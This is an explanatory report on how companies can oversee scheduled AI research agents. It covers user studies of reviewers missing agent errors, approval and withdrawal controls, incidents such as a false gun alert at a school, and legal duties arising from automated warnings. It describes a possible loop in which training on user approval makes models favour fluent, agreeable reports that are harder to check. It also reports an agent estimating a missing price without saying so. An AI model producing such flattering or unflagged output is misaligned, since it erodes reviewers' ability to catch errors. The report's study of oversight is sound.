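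Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. Vendors often treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train their models accordingly. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident, easily skimmed reports, which are even harder to review. They do not claim that anyone has observed the whole loop.

They answer three opposing views. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. The first point is weak for a scheduled research agent, which does return a document. But a search engine shows the user several sources side by side, whereas an agent writing a report has already chosen among them.

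Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that better tools and fuller explanations will solve the problem, but they object that people rarely study explanations closely, that explanations can create unjustified trust, and that no screen design gives a tired reviewer a break. They also dispute the view that well-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people want, will make oversight unnecessary. Nobody has shown this yet, they argue, laws and safety frameworks require oversight now, and training on users' preferences rewards fluent and agreeable answers. Reports would still need review in any case, because even a well-aligned agent can misread a trade article.

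### Three studies of people checking an agent

Researchers can test whether better tools would help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The participants worked with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and records its steps in text and screenshots.

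In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and could correct it while it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Participants found the record of steps long and repetitive, and several had doubts about what the agent was doing but didn't follow them up.

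The second study is closer to push delivery because participants saw finished answers and had to decide whether they were right. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three kinds of summary. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each summary was used with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer most often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Others were satisfied because there was evidence on the screen.

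In the third study, the researchers tested a new display that combined the list of requirements and assumptions with links to the relevant steps, screenshots and websites. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They saw four in the ordinary display and four in the new one, with about five minutes for each and free use of the web.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
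|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence (1–7) when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts were calculated from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published. The new display made people faster, but they accepted exactly as many wrong answers as before and were more confident about them. They made two more correct judgements because they rejected two fewer right answers.

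The study had so few participants that its results are compatible with either a moderate improvement or a moderate decline in accuracy. The increase in misplaced confidence is barely distinguishable from chance. Still, the participants were used to working with agents and knew they were there to look for mistakes. The study supports Mitchell and colleagues' doubts about relying on tools alone. It doesn't test whether oversight erodes skill, because each session lasted an hour.

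It also makes the sampling calculations look optimistic, because they assume that a checker recognises every wrong claim she examines. If she recognised only 13 in 24, as these participants did with whole answers, checking 14 claims would find an error 32% of the time instead of 51%, and checking 45 would find one 71% of the time instead of 90%. Participants also tended to check what was easy, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere, so a program should pick the random sample.

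### Making reviews better

Links from each claim to its source make verification faster. If a link opens the article at the relevant sentence and cuts the time per claim from three minutes to one, a full check of the week's reports takes 8 hours instead of 24. But readers may treat the link as proof and not open it, as some participants did with the evidence on the screen. Links are most useful if the reader has to use them to complete a task, such as ticking off the five claims that matter after reading the passages behind them.

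A list of changes since the last report suits a scheduled agent especially well. If only 10 of the 40 claims in each report are new, verifying those takes 6 hours a week. Some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study asked for something similar when the agent changed its plan, though none of the three studies tested it. The danger is that once the false claim about the Polish supermarket has appeared in one report, it is no longer new, so nobody will check it again. The random sample should therefore include old claims. The list should also include dropped claims and changes of method. Ordinary software should compile it by comparing the two reports, because a model asked to summarise the changes could leave some out.

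A reviewer can act on a specific statement of uncertainty, such as "we found no June sales figures and used May's", more easily than on "moderate confidence". Participants praised the lists of assumptions and liked to see what the agent had searched for and failed to find. But an agent can report only the problems it has noticed. The new display gave a green tick to every requirement the agent had recorded as met, even wrongly, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence. The company can use its random sample to test the agent's labels. If claims marked "certain" turn out wrong as often as the others, readers have no reason to rely on the label.

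Asking readers for their own estimate before they see the agent's is meant to prevent anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it, and add that it leaves a record for later analysis. Push delivery makes this awkward, because a subject line such as "Poland falls to 65" reveals the score before the manager has thought about the question. The company could send a message without the score and reveal it after she has typed her own guess and a reason. That would soon become tiresome, and early evidence suggests that people dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. Asking for an estimate also helps only readers who have something to base one on. It makes most sense before big decisions, such as withdrawing a drink.

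Rotation means moving reviewers between tasks, or between working with AI and without it, so that they stay alert and keep their skills. Swapping reviewers would work poorly for a small company with four languages, since the Spanish manager probably can't read the Polish sources. Alternating between work with and without AI is more practical. Once a month, the Polish manager could read 50 random posts and write her own half-page summary before opening the agent's report. This would take an hour or two, maintain her feel for the market and could help her notice a nickname missing from the agent's query. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotation based on research into fatigue and automation, but they don't report a trial with people who review AI reports.

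They also suggest planting known errors to find out whether reviewers catch them. The company could have someone insert two false claims a month into drafts and remove any that the reviewer misses before the reports go out. After a year it would have 24 results to compare with the 13 in 24 above. A simpler warning sign is the time a review takes. Someone who approves 12 reports in 20 minutes has spent an average of 2.5 seconds on each claim. Both methods involve monitoring employees, and a reviewer who knows she is being timed can leave the report open without reading it.

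### Approval before publication

A named approver is the oldest of these mechanisms, and US broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves, have long experience with it. Their self-regulatory organisation, FINRA, sets out the requirement in *2210. Communications with the Public*. A qualified supervisor, called a registered principal, must approve written material before a firm distributes it to more than 25 retail investors within any 30-day period. A specially qualified supervisory analyst can approve research reports instead.

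Besides checking that each sentence is true, the approver must judge whether the report is fair and balanced, gives a sound basis for evaluating the facts, and includes every material fact whose absence would mislead. The firm must keep a copy with the approver's name, the date of approval and the sources of any statistical table or chart. For material aimed at institutional investors, such as pension funds and banks, the rule lets a firm skip prior approval if it has written procedures, trains its staff and follows up.

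In July 2026, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) proposed to drop the general requirement that retail communications be approved before use and let firms decide, according to risk, which ones need approval. One of its reasons was the potential speed and volume of AI-generated material. Firms would have to consider the complexity of the product, the experience of whoever prepared the text, and whether it makes a recommendation. But as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out, the proposal would still require prior approval for research reports aimed at retail investors. Of the documents firms publish, these most resemble a scheduled agent's report.

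FINRA's findings on fund advertising give some evidence of what approval misses. A qualified principal must approve a document before the firm files it with FINRA. Among 1,315 filings from 2023 to 2025 that contained certain performance rankings or comparisons, FINRA found that 176, or about 13%, broke its rules. FINRA calls this rate relatively low, and some of the violations may have been missing disclosures rather than false statements.

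The drinks company could copy the main features of the system. It would name an approver for each type of report and a deputy for holidays, and record who approved what and when. The approver should know the market and have time set aside for the job. She shouldn't be someone who benefits when a report goes out, which would rule out the manager who bought the agent and wants it to look like a success. (Whether her approval changes who is liable for a mistake is a separate question.)

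The main drawbacks of review are the time it takes her and the delay. If she spends ten minutes reading each of the 12 reports and another 15 verifying its five most important claims, review takes five hours a week. If all the reports are ready when she starts at seven on Monday, the last one goes out at noon. She also can't be on duty all the time, and an illness warning shouldn't wait until she is back. A reasonable compromise is to send the warning at once, clearly marked as unreviewed and without the forecast, while the draft press statement waits for her approval.

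If 5% of claims are wrong, there will be 24 wrong claims each week, and the 60 claims she verifies will include about three of them. She may not recognise all three. The other 21 will go out with her approval, though if she has chosen her 60 well, most of those 21 will be in sentences that nobody acts on.

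## Stopping, correcting and withdrawing reports

Some wrong claims will go out even after a careful approver has checked the report, so the drinks company also needs ways to stop the agent and to correct or withdraw what it has sent. Suppose that at 14:40 on that Thursday, half an hour after the warning about the elderflower drink, the Polish manager notices that 210 of the 240 complaints came from just 12 accounts and repeat the same invented story. The other 30 are about the usual number for a day. She has already phoned one supermarket chain, a colleague in sales has pasted the agent's chart into a presentation, and the next hourly update is due at 15:10.

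### Five powers

| Power | Who should hold it | What they must know | How quickly it must work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | Every regular recipient | That something is wrong | Before the next run, so within minutes in a crisis |
| Change the brief | One named owner | What the company sells now, how it chose the threshold, and what a change does to comparisons | Before the agent restarts, ideally within a day or two |
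| Hold a report before delivery | The approver and a deputy | The market and the evidence behind the report | Between drafting and delivery |
| Reject a conclusion | Whoever has to act on it | Local facts that the agent may lack | Before she acts |
| Withdraw a report after delivery | The approver and the owner of the brief | Who has the report and what they have used it for | Before the next person or program uses it |

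People can override the agent by pausing it, changing its brief, or holding or rejecting its reports. Withdrawing a report means taking it back after delivery and reaching every person and system that has used it.

A pause at 14:45 prevents the 15:10 update if it also stops a run in progress. If pausing only cancels future runs, an update that the agent started at 15:05 will still arrive after a pause at 15:07. A paused agent also sends no warnings about the company's other drinks, and recipients could mistake its silence for a week without news. The software should tell all recipients that the agent is paused and who paused it, and remind them every day until somebody restarts it.

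To prevent a repeat, the head of communications could change the brief so that the agent counts accounts instead of posts. But the number of accounts is never higher than the number of posts, so if she leaves the minimum at 200, the agent will miss some real crises that it would have caught before. She should test the new rule on old posts before switching the agent back on, and use a plain alert in the meantime.

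Holding a report requires time before delivery and someone at work during that time. The Monday run starts at five and the report is due at seven, so the company has to decide in advance what happens if nobody responds. A late Monday report does little harm, so the software can keep holding it, but it should release an illness warning even if nobody has responded.

The Polish manager can reject the forecast of national press coverage and stop phoning retailers, but the head of communications still has the same warning in her inbox and may believe it. The rejection also won't reach the agent unless someone adds it to the stored notes. And a manager isn't really free to reject a report if she has to explain herself whenever she departs from one but never when she follows one.

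Only withdrawal deals with the supermarket chain and the presentation. But withdrawing a warning by mistake when people really are ill could be worse than sending a false one, which is a reason to limit who can withdraw reports. The company can still act quickly by letting any recipient mark a report as "in doubt" to ask everyone to wait while the approver looks into it.

### Controls that vendors describe

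Of the three vendors compared here, Elicit describes its controls most fully. Annamalai explains that users can edit a routine's instructions, pause it, run it early, inspect its work and sources, question a finding, and choose which updates they receive by email. The email setting controls only what reaches the user's inbox. It doesn't let users hold back a report, and the agent may already have changed the shared document.

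The main control that Pulsar describes on its product page for Saga is over the brief. A client's research methods become prompt libraries (stored instructions) with names, versions and owners, which helps the client see who changed a method and when. The page does not mention a way to pause the research, approve reports or withdraw them.

Valona Intelligence's controls mostly concern sources. The company says users can trace each insight to its origin and select which sources the AI may use. This helps them reject a conclusion or keep a bad source out of the next answer. The agent prepares analyses in advance, which leaves time to check them, but the company's product descriptions don't include a step for the client to do so.

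Saga and Valona's agent may still have these controls, since vendors often leave such details to help pages and contracts. A client can learn more from a demonstration than from a list of features, for example by pausing the agent in the middle of a run and checking whether the report still arrives.

AllMind's *Earnings-Triggered Research Automations*, a guide by a company that sells AI research software to investors, gives a more complete list of what to settle beforehand. Each automated report should have an owner, a permitted audience, a contact for problems and an approval step. AllMind also suggests a four-week trial. In the first week the agent works through ten past events, and in the second it runs without delivering reports outside the project team. In the third week analysts receive its reports, with mandatory approval, and in the fourth it covers a small list of companies if its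 citations and failure alerts work. AllMind notes that not every set-up of its own product meets these recommendations automatically.

### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, reviewers in Baltimore County, Maryland, cancelled a false alert within two minutes, but armed police still acted on it. The county's schools use Omnilert, a system that searches security camera images for guns. That evening it flagged a 16-year-old who had been eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. A company spokesperson told The Banner, a local news outlet, that Omnilert staff looked at the image, thought it closely resembled a gun and forwarded it to the school system.

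Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issues the alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06: two school safety officials and a school safety facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it.
- 7:17: the principal reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours.
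- 7:23: the first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

Police pointed guns at the student, handcuffed and searched him, and found only the crisp packet. A lawsuit filed on 17 November 2026 alleges that they handcuffed and searched all four friends. *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the four, lists the company, the county, the school board and individual officials as defendants. No court has yet tested the allegations. Omnilert said it was reviewing the lawsuit and was "truly sorry" for the students' fear, according to *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of press reports.

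Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Banner reported the findings. Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and enlarged the image. The cancellation came as a separate text, which someone zooming in on a phone could easily overlook. The principal tried to contact safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the grounds.

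So she apparently received the cancellation on her phone but did not notice it. According to the lawsuit, she also sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active. A screenshot does not update when an alert is cancelled. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) reports that, according to the lawsuit, the officers who drew their guns had not seen the cancellation either. After the search, one of them said, "It's the Omnilert."

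The three reviewers had the power to reject the alert and used it quickly and correctly. Everything that went wrong afterwards happened in texts and phone calls outside the Omnilert system, which their rejection couldn't stop. Under the schools' rules, only the safety department validates or cancels alerts, and other staff receive them "for awareness purposes". But a principal who receives a picture of an apparent gunman outside her school will feel she has to act. The rule can't have been very clear, since the schools' spokesperson first told The Banner that the principal had followed protocol, then clarified that administrators should deal directly with central security staff.

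Cancellation was also routine. Staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police, so the county needed to be able to cancel alerts reliably even more than it needed to send them reliably.

The Inspector General recommended that the schools review how many people receive alerts and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of texts, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends its alerts only to the security team, which reviews them before involving the police. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law wants police dispatch systems to log cancellations automatically, and dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending officers. This last proposal seems the most promising because it would work even if the person passing on the alert had missed the cancellation. But the dispatcher would have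 to know that the call began with an AI alert, and at Kenwood that information seems to have been lost as the alert was passed on.

### An old earthquake and a false headline

In June 2017 the *Los Angeles Times* reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Santa Barbara that had happened in 1925. Quakebot, the newspaper's program for turning US Geological Survey alerts into short news stories, wrote the report. Researchers had corrected the old earthquake's location in a database, and the Survey's software treated the correction as a new event and issued an alert dated 2025.

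A simple rule that holds any alert with the wrong date would have stopped the story without delaying genuine alerts. AllMind warns of the same fault in financial research, where a corrected company document can trigger a second report as though the correction were news. The newspaper deleted its automated tweet and explained the mistake. This error was unusually easy to recognize because anyone in Santa Barbara could tell that the ground hadn't moved, whereas a manager in Warsaw can't check a report about complaints in Spain by direct observation.

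Apple's news summaries went wrong in a different way, because the people who knew the summaries were wrong had none of the five powers. Apple's software condensed notifications from news apps and showed the result under the publisher's name. In December 2024 it falsely reported, under the BBC's name, that the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive had shot himself. The BBC, whose own article was correct, complained on 13 December but could not correct the summary or stop the next one. In January another summary announced the winner of the world darts championship before the final had been played. Apple first promised clearer labelling, then suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps on 16 January 2025, 34 days after the complaint.

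The suspension prevented new false headlines but did not correct the old ones for people who had read them. Errors about companies named in the Monday report can also go uncorrected. If the agent wrongly writes that a supermarket chain has dropped the elderflower drink, the chain could quickly correct the mistake, but it never sees the report.

### When other software reads the reports

A colleague who hears that a report was wrong can usually remember what she did with it. Software can't be relied on for this unless somebody has designed it to keep track. How hard the correction is depends on how the program uses the report:

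- A program may fetch the report each time it needs it. Correcting the original then fixes later answers but leaves the earlier ones wrong.
- It may keep its own copy, in a search index or in an agent's notes. Somebody has to delete or replace that copy as well.
- It may calculate something new from the report, such as a quarterly average or a sales forecast. The error is then part of a number that no longer looks like a quotation from anything, and someone has to redo the calculation.

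The first research by Valona's agent became available on 30 October 2026 through the company's AI Assistant and Custom AI Analysis services. Over the next fortnight, these services drew on the research and the associated financial data more than 13,000 times, Business Quarter reported, citing the company. Any one finding will have been irrelevant to most of those uses, and the figure doesn't show how many people read the answers. But if a wrong number appeared in just one use in 500, it would have affected at least 26 answers in two weeks.

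Research is harder to track once it leaves the vendor's own products. In June, Valona Intelligence (2026) launched an MCP server to bring its research into companies' own AI systems. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting AI programs to outside data. A vendor can record what a client's system has fetched, but normally can't see what the system wrote using that research or who received the result.

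Corrections also get lost at each step. Suppose five recipients of a report each use it in two documents, and each of those documents feeds into two more. An error in the report may then need correcting in 35 places: 5 copies of the report, 10 first-generation documents and 20 second-generation ones. If a correction gets through each step 90% of the time, it reaches 90% of the copies, 81% of the first generation and 73% of the second, leaving an average of about eight of the 35 uncorrected.

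### What a workable withdrawal needs

Every report needs an identifying number, a version and a visible status, preferably shown on the report itself. Omnilert's notifications can include an alert's status (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*), but at Kenwood the crucial news came in a separate text. If the drinks company's managers open reports through a link, the same link can show "withdrawn" in large letters above the old text. The old text should stay because people need to see what they relied on. A report sent as an attachment, like a screenshot, can't be updated this way.

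AllMind also recommends recording which versions of the prompt, model and workflow produced each report. The company can then find every report with the same fault and withdraw them together, for example if the agent has been counting posts from a faulty feed since 3 March or a new prompt has made it drop old complaints.

The company also needs a record of who received each report and how they used it. Software can log who opened a report and which programs fetched it, but not that the Polish manager mentioned it on the phone. The company has to rely on people to note when they pass on a claim in a call or presentation, or base a decision on it. They won't do this for every claim, so it makes sense to ask only about those that leave the company or cost money. A shorter mailing list makes the record easier to keep, but it can also mean that when a report identifies a real problem, nobody who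 received it is available.

For software, a correction notice has to consist of fixed fields that a program can act on without interpreting an apology. The notice for the elderflower warning might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Report | Poland warning, Thursday 14:10, version 1 |
| Status | Withdrawn at 15:02 by the head of communications |
| Claims affected | Number of complaints; forecast of press coverage |
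| Reason | 12 accounts posted 210 of the 240 complaints |
| Replacement | Version 2 |
| Required action | Delete stored copies, redo calculations, confirm |

Listing the affected claims spares people from throwing out a whole report because of one bad sentence. Without the confirmation, the company knows only that it sent the notice. A program that uses reports should also check their status before each use, in case a notice never arrived.

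Expiry dates are a safeguard for when notices fail. The 14:10 warning could expire at 15:10, when the next update is due. A program that finds an expired report would have to look for a newer one, and a person opening the link would see that she needs to check. At Kenwood, the alert was 13 minutes old when the principal reported it, so a ten-minute limit might have prompted her to look at its status. But a real gunman is still dangerous after ten minutes, so people should treat expiry as a reason to check, not as a sign that the danger has passed. Expiry dates also don't help with copies that omit them.

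The company can test these procedures with a drill. It sends a harmless report containing one made-up claim, clearly labelled as a test, withdraws it after an hour, and counts how many people and programs still have the old version. A drill for the hourly updates should take place late on a Friday, when the approver is likely to be travelling.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

EU law contains a version of some of these powers. Article 14 of the AI Act concerns AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Once the rules for such systems apply, their developers will have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures have to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate, to:

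- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 14's stop button corresponds to pausing the agent, and disregarding the output corresponds to rejecting a conclusion. Reversing the output comes closest to withdrawing a report, but Article 14 doesn't expressly require anyone to trace and inform the people who already have it. This gap mattered at Kenwood, where the police came even though reviewers had understood the image and rejected the alert in two minutes, which is the kind of override Article 14 describes.

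Most market research agents fall outside Article 14 because they aren't high-risk systems. That category covers certain products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices, and a list of sensitive uses in areas including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit, policing, migration, justice and elections. The list doesn't include counting complaints about soft drinks. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, so an agent with the same model and weekly schedule could qualify if it were intended to evaluate individual employees or influence how people vote. The drinks company will therefore have to negotiate the Monday report's stop button and withdrawal notices with the vendor.

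## What a report obliges its recipient to do

Stop buttons and withdrawal notices deal with wrong reports, but a correct warning can also get a company into trouble if nobody acts on it. Many legal duties depend on what the company knew and when. A scheduled agent delivers a timestamped warning whether or not anyone is there to read it. If people are later hurt, their lawyers can use that warning to argue that the company had notice of the danger (that it knew or should have known).

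Actual knowledge is what a person is aware of, and constructive knowledge is what the law treats her as knowing because a reasonable person in her position would have found out. Courts decide what a company knows by what certain people in it know, and the rules for choosing those people vary by country and by legal duty. Software doesn't count as one of them, so a message in an inbox proves only that the information was available.

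Some duties require actual knowledge, but others can arise without it. Under the EU's General Food Law of 2002, a food company must immediately start to withdraw a product if it "considers or has reason to believe" that the product breaks food safety requirements. A company can have reason to believe this before anyone there has considered it.

### Three contamination warnings

Suppose the agent warns at 9:20 on the Saturday of a long weekend that 260 people in Germany say the company's apple drink smells of cleaning fluid. The German manager opens the message at 8:30 on Tuesday, along with the 71 hourly updates that followed it. The drink is contaminated, and shops have kept selling it in the three days since the warning.

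Nobody had actual knowledge before Tuesday. American commercial law has an unusually exact test for constructive knowledge. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted with variations, a notice takes effect for an organisation when it reaches the person handling the transaction, or when it would have reached that person if the organisation had followed reasonable routines for passing on important information. The rule covers commercial transactions such as sales, so it applies to food safety only by analogy, but it is still sensible to ask whether a reasonable drinks company would have someone on duty for contamination warnings over a long weekend. It probably would, and this company's own brief asks for warnings "on any day" and "at once", so it would be hard for the company to argue that it didn't expect one on a Saturday.

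Suppose the German manager had grown tired of hourly updates in April and set her email to file everything from the agent in a folder she never opens. She would still have no actual knowledge, but the argument for constructive knowledge would be stronger, because the warning would have stayed unread for good rather than just for a weekend. Her opponents might also allege wilful blindness, which courts often treat as equal to actual knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a person to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The manager wouldn't meet that test if she only wanted a tidy inbox, but she might if she set up the folder after a colleague had mentioned a funny smell at the bottling plant.

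In the third case, the manager reads the warning on Saturday, but the agent has already raised 39 false alarms that month, so she assumes this is another and deletes it. She has actual knowledge of the warning, though not of the contamination. If the warning was true, a court would ask whether her response was reasonable.

After 39 false alarms and no real ones, a standard rule of thumb puts the chance that the next one is real at 1 in 41. American courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, under which a precaution is due if its burden is less than the probability of harm times the size of the loss. A ten-minute call to the bottling plant is therefore due if contamination would do harm equivalent to losing more than 410 minutes, or about seven hours, and a contaminated drink would do far more harm than that. So the false alarms justify a quick check in place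 of a recall, but they don't justify doing nothing. They also give the company actual knowledge that its warning system doesn't work, so leaving the threshold unchanged for another month would be hard to defend.

### Day zero in drug safety

EU law already requires drug companies to report a serious suspected side effect within 15 days of learning of it, and a non-serious one within 90 days. Since September 2025, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has sent companies automated monthly reports on whether they meet these deadlines.

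The countdown starts on "day zero", which is generally the date on which anyone on the company's staff, or a contractor acting for it, has enough information to determine that a case meets four minimum criteria: a suspected reaction, a suspect medicine, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. This rule is in EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which took effect in the EU on 18 March 2026. FDA published the American version, *E2D(R1) Post-Approval Safety Data* (2026), that same month.

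The start of the clock also depends on where the case turns up:

| Source | Day zero |
|---|---|
| The company's own website or social media page | When someone posts sufficient information |
| An outside platform that the company monitors in a planned way | When the company or its contractor, reviewing the data, identifies a valid case |
| Scientific literature | When the company or its contractor identifies sufficient information |

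Under the first row, if an agent checks the company's website every Monday and a patient posts there just after the agent finishes, seven of the 15 days will have passed before the next check.

Suppose a drug company has an agent that reads a patient forum the company doesn't run every night. On Saturday 5 December, the agent flags a post in which a 54-year-old woman, who gives her name, writes that the company's tablets put her in hospital with bleeding. An employee opens the agent's report on Tuesday. The company has 15 days to report the case, so the deadline is 20 December if the period starts when the agent flags the post, or 23 December if it starts when the employee opens the report. If the report had gone to a folder nobody reads, the company would miss a deadline it didn't know about under the first rule and have no deadline under the second.

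The wording supports both dates. The general rule refers to "personnel", which a program is not, and for outside platforms the guideline adds that day zero isn't necessarily the date the company accessed the data. That favours Tuesday. But if the company has named the agent as its method of review, the review arguably identified the case when the agent flagged it. Otherwise a company could stretch its 15 days by leaving reports unopened. The vendor's involvement complicates this further, because a contractor's awareness also counts and the drug company remains responsible for reporting on time regardless of the contract. Counting from the agent's flag is safer, and it leaves the company only a few days less to report.

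Regulators haven't settled the point, and the ICH E2D(R1) guideline has no rule for AI agents. According to EMA's *Overview of comments received on ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2024), the trade association Medicines for Europe wanted the reporting clock for literature to start when a company "receives" sufficient information. The final text uses "identifies", which gives a company more room to argue that the clock hasn't started if it has received a search result but not yet read it.

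That room is limited. In the same set of comments, the European CRO Federation, which represents contract research companies, quotes guidance from EU inspectors on local medical journals and meeting abstracts. Day zero for these must fall within seven days of the company receiving them, because it should have reviewed them by then. This is close to constructive knowledge with a seven-day limit. According to EMA's *Coordination of pharmacovigilance inspections*, inspectors can also ask for documents about a company's electronic systems, including those held by the vendor.

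More guidance is coming. In *ICH E2D and ICH E2B updates*, van Haren, Touraille and Paternoster-Howe (2025) said that regulators would revise the EU's detailed rules on side-effect reports and provisionally hoped to consult on the revision at the end of 2026. The current version took effect in November 2017. EMA also expects to consult in spring 2027 on a set of questions and answers that appears to cover AI in drug safety. One likely starting point is *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a report by CIOMS's international group of experts that EMA (2026) has called an important foundation for future guidance. Its preface says that AI is useful in this field only with human decision-making, but that doesn't settle when the reporting clock starts.

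Most posts that an agent finds won't trigger the reporting deadline. A username alone doesn't show that a real patient exists, and a report that "a few patients experienced" bleeding isn't a case until the company can connect the reaction to a specific person. But if an agent summarises the posts by reporting only that about twenty people mention bleeding, it may drop the names and ages that made three of those mentions reportable.

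### Red flags and directors

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors for failing to oversee the business. The leading case is *Caremark* (1996), about a health-care company that had to pay roughly $250 million for paying doctors who referred patients to it. The judge approved a settlement and wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them important information. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors fail in this duty if they don't set up any such system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore what it shows. Lawyers call the warnings that directors ignore "red flags".

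*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned the first kind of failure, although it is often cited for red flags. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, a dangerous bacterium, and three people died. The complaint alleged that managers had received worrying test results for years but that the results never reached the board, which had no food safety committee and no regular time for discussing the subject. The court allowed the case to proceed, but it settled before anyone established whether the directors were liable. If the drinks company had a Delaware parent, and contamination warnings went to country managers with no route to the parent's board, the parent's directors could face a similar claim.

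*Clovis Oncology*, decided later in 2019, is closer to a case of ignored reports. Directors of a drug developer had allegedly seen reports showing that the company was counting trial results in a way the trial's rules didn't allow. The court also let that case go ahead.

An automated report could count as a red flag if it reached the directors, pointed to unlawful conduct or a serious compliance failure, and they consciously did nothing. Shareholders have to show bad faith, so carelessness isn't enough. The unopened Saturday warning therefore wouldn't make a director liable, nor would an honest belief that the fortieth alarm was false. A board paper listing six uninvestigated contamination warnings about one plant would create a much greater risk of liability. The risk is more immediate for senior officers than for directors, since a Delaware court held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that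 officers too must watch for red flags in their own area and report them upwards.

The law described so far is established for warnings that came from people or from ordinary company records. Extending it to an agent's unverified message is an extrapolation, though a plausible one, because the test concerns what directors knew, regardless of who told them. But directors would have a better excuse for ignoring a source that had raised 39 false alarms than for ignoring an auditor.

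### Is it safer not to look?

A cautious lawyer might advise the drinks company to cancel the agent, because then there would be no Saturday message and no unread folder for an opponent to find. Drug safety rules support this argument. Companies have no duty to screen outside platforms for side effects, as van Haren and colleagues also point out, but a company that does so in a planned way has to document the work and deal with every side effect it identifies. The guideline lists social listening, which is what Saga does, as an example. The marketing department can't leave this to others, because guidelines from EPHMRA (2026), a healthcare market research association, apply the reporting duties to staff in market research, business insights and marketing, and to their subcontractors.

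Failing to look can itself be a breach. Drug companies must regularly screen their own platforms, and the claim in *Marchand* was that the board had no way of hearing about contamination. EU product liability law also generally makes a manufacturer liable for injuries from a defective product even if it didn't know about the defect, so three more days of sales can only add claimants.

Expectations about monitoring can rise as well. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed forecasts that would have kept them in port, and lost the barges they were towing in a storm off the American coast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand, the judge who later proposed the formula, held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Someone may eventually make the same argument about research agents. The argument would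 be weak today, because radios were cheap and the forecasts were good, while an agent that is wrong 39 times a month is unreliable and takes a lot of effort to follow.

The case for not looking is therefore convincing only for subjects that the company has no duty to watch and no staff to follow up. For those, it can narrow the brief. The EMA guideline allows this for outside platforms, where a company must carry out its planned review of the data but needn't search beyond it. Its documentation must state the objectives, the sources, the data and period covered, the method of review, and what happens to any side effects that turn up. That list covers most of what a good brief needs, including an item that the drinks company forgot. The company could drop jokes about the label from its brief, for example, but should keep reports of illness. An email explaining that illness was left out "so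 that we don't have to know" would be worse in court than the unread warning.

### Recipients and records

Each type of warning needs one named recipient and a deputy. A contamination warning should go to someone who can stop sales, such as the quality manager, rather than to the head of communications. If it goes to five people, each may assume that another is dealing with it. Especially at weekends, the software should ask the recipient to confirm that she has read the warning, and phone the deputy if she hasn't done so within, say, half an hour.

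If she sets a warning aside, she should record why. For the fortieth alarm, the entry might read: "Saturday, 10:05. Compared the batch codes in 12 posts with the plant's cleaning log. The codes come from three plants and none logged a fault. Lab will test two stored bottles today. Reopen if five posts name the same batch." If the drink later turns out to be contaminated, this entry shows that she made a reasonable check with the information she had, whereas "Noise again, ignore" would show that she dismissed the warning without one.

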